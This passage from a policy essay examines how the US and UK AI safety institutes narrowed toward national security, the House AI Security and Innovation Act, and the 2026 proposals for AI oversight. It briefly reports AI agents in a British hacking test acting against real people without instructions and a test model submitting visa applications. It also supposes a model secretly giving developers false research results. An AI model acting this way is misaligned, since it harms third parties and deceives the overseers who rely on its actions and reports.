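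Futerman applied this to *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which urged America to win the race to superintelligence. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner discussed the danger of misaligned AI, but Futerman read him as presenting China as the main threat.

Sears' cases don't settle whether framing causes failure. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer gave no country a military advantage, so governments could consider humanity's interests without giving one up. Nuclear weapons did give countries a military advantage, which may explain both the nationalist language and the failure to control them. If AI also gives countries such an advantage, changing the language advocates use may not change what governments want.

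*Please Don't Win the AI Race* attributes the talk of a race to the leading American AI companies and the Trump administration, but some advocacy groups repeated it. Leicht gives an example of how this weakened their position. In 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's framework for limiting exports of computing power, which most AI policy specialists wanted to keep, and allowed large sales to the Middle East. It justified the decision with the same argument about winning the race that AI policy groups had been endorsing for months. Officials would probably have made the decision anyway, but those groups were badly placed to object to the reasoning.

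This example is more relevant to the American renaming than to the British one, because only Lutnick told his testers to help their country dominate. An advocate could reasonably accept Kyle's version of security but reject Lutnick's.

Leicht has become less hopeful that advocates can prevent securitisation. In March 2025 he thought it was avoidable and accused companies, defence contractors and safety advocates of bringing it about by predicting it. By August 2026 he expected it to happen whatever these groups said, because powerful models had frightened senior officials. He now recommends dividing authority among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators so that the intelligence agencies don't hold all of it. If he is right about the cause, advocates' choice of words in 2025 mattered less than both sides of this debate assumed.

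### Whose harms come first?

The security framing also divides AI safety advocates from people who work on rights and fairness. When Kyle ruled out work on bias at the institute, he excluded the subject that many of those people consider most urgent. Axios reported a practical objection from Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, who warned against neatly separating problems of bias from problems of dangerous content. He also feared that politicians would come to treat all of AI safety as a dispute about censorship.

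But the two groups disagreed before the renamings. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to arguments about extinction, not security. According to the paper, extinction arguments attract money by making every other problem look small. One example it gives is Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

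Soares' remedy would therefore not reduce this division, and might deepen it. Someone who cares about biased hiring software gains little if advocates stop talking about hackers and start talking about human extinction. For that person, the security framing has some advantages, since in Britain it still allowed work on fraud and child abuse.

Advocates who accept the loss of work on bias usually argue that a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system could kill millions of people, and that few institutions can test for such dangers. Their opponents answer that discrimination is harming people now, while the larger dangers are uncertain. Both sides could agree on every fact about the institutes and still disagree about how to weigh a present injustice against a possible catastrophe.

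The security framing could also separate safety advocates from potential allies. Leicht lists work related to AI ethics, copyright and liability among the subjects that have no natural appeal to the Trump administration, so groups that specialise in them can't adopt the framing even if they want to. He is also wary of new alliances with these groups. In 2025 he warned safety advocates against seeking quick wins with campaigners on jobs or the environment, because doing so could tie advocates to unpopular laws. Advocates who take that advice will have fewer allies if the next government cares more about workers and consumers than about China.

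An advocate who fears extinction but borrows the other camp's issues, such as deepfakes, can face the same doubts about candour as one who talks about Iran's nuclear programme. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before it concentrated on superintelligence. A commenter on Alfour's essay called that campaign misleading and suspected that the group's real aim had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its arguments.

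### Have safety advocates lowered the standard for military AI?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, makes a separate charge. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of replacing long-established safety engineering methods with vague substitutes, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They argue that this makes it easier to put unreliable models into weapons systems and critical infrastructure.

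Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of risk in nuclear power. In Starr's division of labor, engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it might kill, and society then decides, through its democratic institutions, how much of that risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit similar to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

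Engineers can turn such decisions into requirements for particular equipment. Under one common scale, a safety system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one at the lowest level may fail as often as once in ten. A safety case then has to show that a specific system meets the requirement.

Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies have mixed up these steps. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, refers to setting a target based on a safety case. In traditional engineering, the target is set first, through a public decision about acceptable risk, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. A company that sets the target from its own analysis decides how much risk other people must accept.

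They also object to testing general abilities. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and do not certify vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on a broad set of tasks can't show that it is fit to choose military targets. They criticise an American defence task force for relying on capability evaluations, and write that the British institute takes a similar approach.

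The charge complicates the debate among advocates because Khlaaf and Myers West also argue from national security. They say that rushing to adopt AI would fill American defences with software that adversaries can manipulate, and they reject the claim that competition with China justifies the rush. A government that takes security seriously could therefore decide to buy less AI.

Khlaaf responded to the British renaming in similar terms. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), she noted the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and welcomed signs that the institute might examine the weaknesses of models in military use. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get those models approved before they were ready. She also wanted the evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry, though the institute depends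 on such partnerships for access to unreleased models.

Her warning would be justified if the armed forces treated the institute's reports as proof that a model was fit for use. The published reports mostly cover what a malicious person could do with a model or how it behaves in simulations, and they don't offer such proof. For example, a finding that a model can carry out a cyberattack is not an endorsement of the model.

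Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they dismiss fears about models acting on their own as speculative, since agents did that in the British hacking test. However, the incident also supports their demand for explicit limits. The institute could report how often each model misbehaved, but engineers can't use that rate to judge whether a model is safe until someone with public authority decides what rate is acceptable.

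## Can a narrowed mandate be widened again?

Either government could widen its institute's mandate without passing a law, because ministers narrowed both mandates by announcement. US officials have already begun to treat AI agents that act without instructions as a danger, but they have put a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, rather than the center, in charge of the response. Work on discrimination is less likely to return, because none of the main American proposals of 2026 appears to require it.

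### How a temporary mandate hardens

Anton Leicht warned in 2025 that a move towards national security would be irreversible. He could be right even if nobody decides to make the change permanent.

Suppose a minister tells a testing body to concentrate on hackers and weapons. In the first month, another minister could undo this with a press release, but reversal gets harder as the body settles into the work. It recruits people who know how to attack networks, and its managers plan next year's tests around what those people can do. The budget request promises a certain number of these tests, and finance officials judge the body by whether it delivers them. Some tests depend on secret information, so staff need security clearances, and outsiders without them can't check the results or easily take the jobs. The intelligence agencies that supply the secrets want a say in who sees the findings.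 Finally, the legislature writes the existing tasks into law, and a later minister needs votes to change them.

After five years, a director who wanted to study biased outputs would have no specialists, budget or recent results to build on, though neither country has reached that point.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written into statute | No | No, but a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |
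| Budget tied to security tasks | No; the published plan pays for "current operations" | Partly; NIST has requested extra money for particular kinds of test |
| Specialist hiring | Yes, including from intelligence agencies, but also for work on misalignment | Planned; the new posts depend on NIST's request |
| Secret work that needs cleared staff | Some | Yes, but the main classified tests are outside the center |
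| Control by intelligence or White House officials | No; the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, though a former GCHQ official was running it in May 2026 | Partly; officials asked the center to report informally to a White House office |

Hiring has probably made the British mandate easier to widen, because the institute has people who run trials with thousands of participants to measure how chatbots affect them. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups than to others would need many of the same skills. Secrecy is more of an obstacle, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to the New York Times, and outsiders can't build on all of it.

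In the United States, control has changed more than anything else. Trump's June order created classified hacking tests, and the Federation of American Scientists reads it as having the NSA both set and apply the standard. A later president could revoke that order in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's. But the people who had designed and run the tests would still work for the NSA, and the center would have to recruit or borrow its own staff.

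### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, wanted to put the American institute into law when it still had "safety" in its name. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the institute, Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that he had sponsored such a bill in the previous Congress and planned to try again. At a later hearing, Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the center should have a basis in law, but wanted it to focus on "what NIST is really good at".

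Obernolte introduced the new bill on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. A draft from two days earlier still had "Standards" instead of "Security" in its table of contents. The director's main duties would be to:

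- Improve protection against misuse and against attacks on models, such as tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).
- Make voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Evaluate frontier systems from the United States and foreign adversaries, security flaws, malign foreign activity, and "any relevant artificial intelligence system" the director chooses.
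- Help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, including on reliability, robustness and interpretability, and find out whether developers follow them.
- Compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries.
- Take any other action needed to measure AI risks, help others exchange information about them, or keep the United States in the lead.

Much of this resembles Lutnick's 2025 list, but the bill would strengthen the center's links with the security agencies. Lutnick told the center to lead unclassified evaluations, and the bill would add classified ones. The director would have to consult the intelligence agencies and the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

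Under the bill, the center's director would also have no power to make or enforce rules, and federal, state and local governments could not use information that a company shares with the center to regulate the company's related activities. A future president who wanted the center to set binding limits would have to persuade Congress to amend the law.

Other clauses would give the center some protection against the interference it experienced in 2026. The director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so officials elsewhere would find it harder to justify an order to stop. The director would also take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

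That protection has limits. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill would not prevent a dismissal like Collin Burns's. The center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company provided, and a developer embarrassed by a test result might argue that the result revealed such information.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred?

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the Trump administration requested for 2027. Obernolte proposed $100 million because he thought the lower sum would not cover the center's responsibilities. According to Roll Call, Babin also supported an increase but did not want the amount to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew his amendment, saying lawmakers would have a better idea of the right figure when the bill was ready for a full House vote.

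He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on specialist hiring. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could recruit up to 15 technical experts outside the normal government pay rules. That would help the center compete with AI companies for staff, but those 15 people would have to cover hacking, biology, Chinese models and any other subjects the director added.

A small budget can narrow a broad mandate. If the center can afford only a few major evaluations a year, the director will probably spend the money on subjects that Congress named and that security agencies ask about. Evaluations for misalignment would then have to rely on whatever money was left.

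Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill. Roll Call reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for three years, then end the center's authority. The center would certify private auditors to check whether large developers followed their own safety frameworks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Would the bill allow work on misalignment?

Obernolte's bill, as introduced, would allow the center to work on misalignment, although a director with no interest in the subject could do very little about it. The words "misalignment", "loss of control" and "safety" do not appear in the bill. But the center's general task is to measure AI risks, "including" those to national and economic security, so the director could study other risks too. The director could also evaluate any relevant AI system, and the clause on frontier systems doesn't restrict the kind of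 evaluation.

An agent that broke into a network without being told to would be easy to fit into the bill, because the break-in would expose a security flaw. A model that secretly gave its developers false research results would be harder to fit, though the director could call this a risk to economic security, treat it as a question of reliability, or rely on the open-ended clauses. Getting access to models would be a bigger problem, because the voluntary agreements are for testing risks to national or economic security. A developer could refuse to provide an unreleased model for a study it thought was outside that scope.

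The House Science Committee made the bill somewhat more useful for this work before approving it 29 to 0. According to the committee, members added standards for AI agents, interpretability research, and a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems help build more capable AI with little human involvement.

The bill does less to cover domestic harms. Foushee proposed adding assessments of AI's risks to children, then withdrew the amendment. The bill does not rule out work on discrimination, which Kyle excluded in Britain, and a determined director could use its open-ended clauses to justify that work. But the bill does not require it, so a director could also ignore discrimination without neglecting a duty.

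Congress could also widen the government's work without changing the center. On the same day, the committee approved a bill for NIST to develop ways of detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin, work the agency had dropped from its partners' agreement in March 2025. Another bill would have NIST run a voluntary program to track AI failures as well as security vulnerabilities.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass Obernolte's bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

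### Agents give officials a reason to widen it

The incidents of 2026 gave officials examples of AI causing trouble without an attacker. In the British institute's hacking test, agents acted against real people and organisations without being told to. In October, White House officials took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

These cases also changed what advocates were willing to ask for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had welcomed the American renaming in 2025, joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition described the summer's incidents as evidence of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The coalition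 also mentioned national security but did not rely on it.

The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Groups with very different concerns could agree on a frontier AI law, despite disputes over whose harms should come first. However, they listed additional protections for children who use chatbots among measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not among their minimum demands.

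### The White House accord

Trump answered with a voluntary agreement. He and the heads of leading AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it provided for independent audits and protection against "unintended system access", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That phrase could cover both a human intruder and an agent that enters a network on its own. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

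Axios was unimpressed by the terms, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance presented cooperation with companies as preferable to regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by the 31st they would form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor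 model safety’*, points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet tested anything. But "model safety" covers more than attacks by criminals or foreign states, and an auditor could examine how a company stops its agents from exceeding their instructions. That would widen what the companies check but not the center's mandate. The companies would hire the auditors themselves, and the public might never see the reports.

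### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three proposals that would go much further, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

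Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. In July, Obernolte sponsored the original version, which was meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws by setting uniform national rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). He has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

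Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act would widen the center's mandate most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so a company could not avoid liability by showing that no human had ordered an attack. The center could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which in practice would let it ban AI research with no humans involved.

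This is close to what people who worry about loss of control have asked for. But the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders much sooner.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects of such bills. Trump would still have to sign them, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto. His administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in September. He might accept a law that kept testing voluntary, since Kratsios supports giving the center a legal basis, but he seems very unlikely to sign the SAFE AI Act as drafted.

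### The Super Intelligence Force

The main push in the other direction is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would head it. Intelligence director Jay Clayton is the chair, and the vice chairs are defence undersecretary Emil Michael, Scott Kupor, and trade commission chairman Andrew Ferguson.

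The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

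The term "model control" suggests that officials no longer think only about what people do with AI. The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action." However, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

The subject has grown wider, but control has moved closer to the security agencies. Michael is to build the system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run the working group on the accord. If incident reports go mainly to defence and intelligence officials, the center's researchers may not see enough of them to learn why AI agents misbehave.

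The White House already seems to regard the task force as its answer to questions about AI safety. When the Associated Press asked about the center's leadership and reporting, the White House issued a statement about the task force and the report on risks but did not respond to specific questions, according to ABC News.

Leicht's prediction that a narrowed mandate can't be widened again looks too strong for misalignment. Lutnick gave the center a list of tasks that omitted loss of control, but less than 18 months later the center had helped write guidance on the subject and the president's task force had commissioned a report on it. His prediction looks more accurate on secrecy and on who controls the work, because the new interest in misalignment has not restored the center's freedom to publish.

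### Britain's unfinished plan

Britain has less to undo because its institute kept working on loss of control. It would mainly need to restore work on bias and discrimination, which Kyle excluded in a press release and a letter. His successors could reverse that decision in the same way.

A law could make the mandate more secure, but it could also entrench the exclusion. By December 2026, ministers had still not carried out their plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. If they return to it, they will have to decide whether to describe the institute's subject as security threats or as serious harm from advanced AI. The first description would make Kyle's narrower mandate harder to change, while the second would let a future director study discrimination without Parliament's permission.

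The institute's move to the Cabinet Office does not by itself favour either a broad or a narrow mandate. The Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister, who can protect an unpopular research programme or end it quickly.

### What would show that the narrowing is permanent?

Some of the evidence should arrive early in 2027.

| What to watch | Sign of a lasting narrowing | Sign of a temporary one |
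|---|---|---|
| A law for the American center | Congress removes the open-ended clauses and the duty to follow autonomous AI research | Congress keeps them and provides enough money to use them |
| Published American evaluations | The center reports only on foreign models | It reports on named American models, including how they behave without an attacker |
| The task force's decisions, due by 12 February | Defence or intelligence agencies take over work on model control | The center gets that work, with staff and access to incident reports |
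| Audits under the White House accord | Auditors check mainly for hacking and weapons, and report in private | They also check for uninstructed behaviour, and publish what they find |
| New specialists | Almost all work on hacking, biology or foreign AI | Some study misalignment or effects on ordinary users |
| British work on discrimination | Ministers leave it excluded, and no other body can test unreleased models for it | Ministers restore it, or give another body that access |

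A new name would be weak evidence of whether a mandate had widened. Obernolte's bill has "security" in its title but leaves more room for research on misalignment than Lutnick's list did, and American officials now talk freely about "safety" while withholding test results.

If the center's mandate stays narrow until Trump leaves office in January 2029, that will show only that he didn't want to widen it. If a later president who favours broader testing also keeps it narrow, the staff, budget and secrecy rules may have become too hard to change. Britain is a small test of this kind. Its government was never hostile to the institute, and the prime minister has changed since the renaming, but by October 2026 the institute had listed no work on discrimination.

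The House bill would force the United States to reconsider, because the center's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. If it became law in early 2027, the legal basis would expire in early 2032, about three years into the next presidential term.
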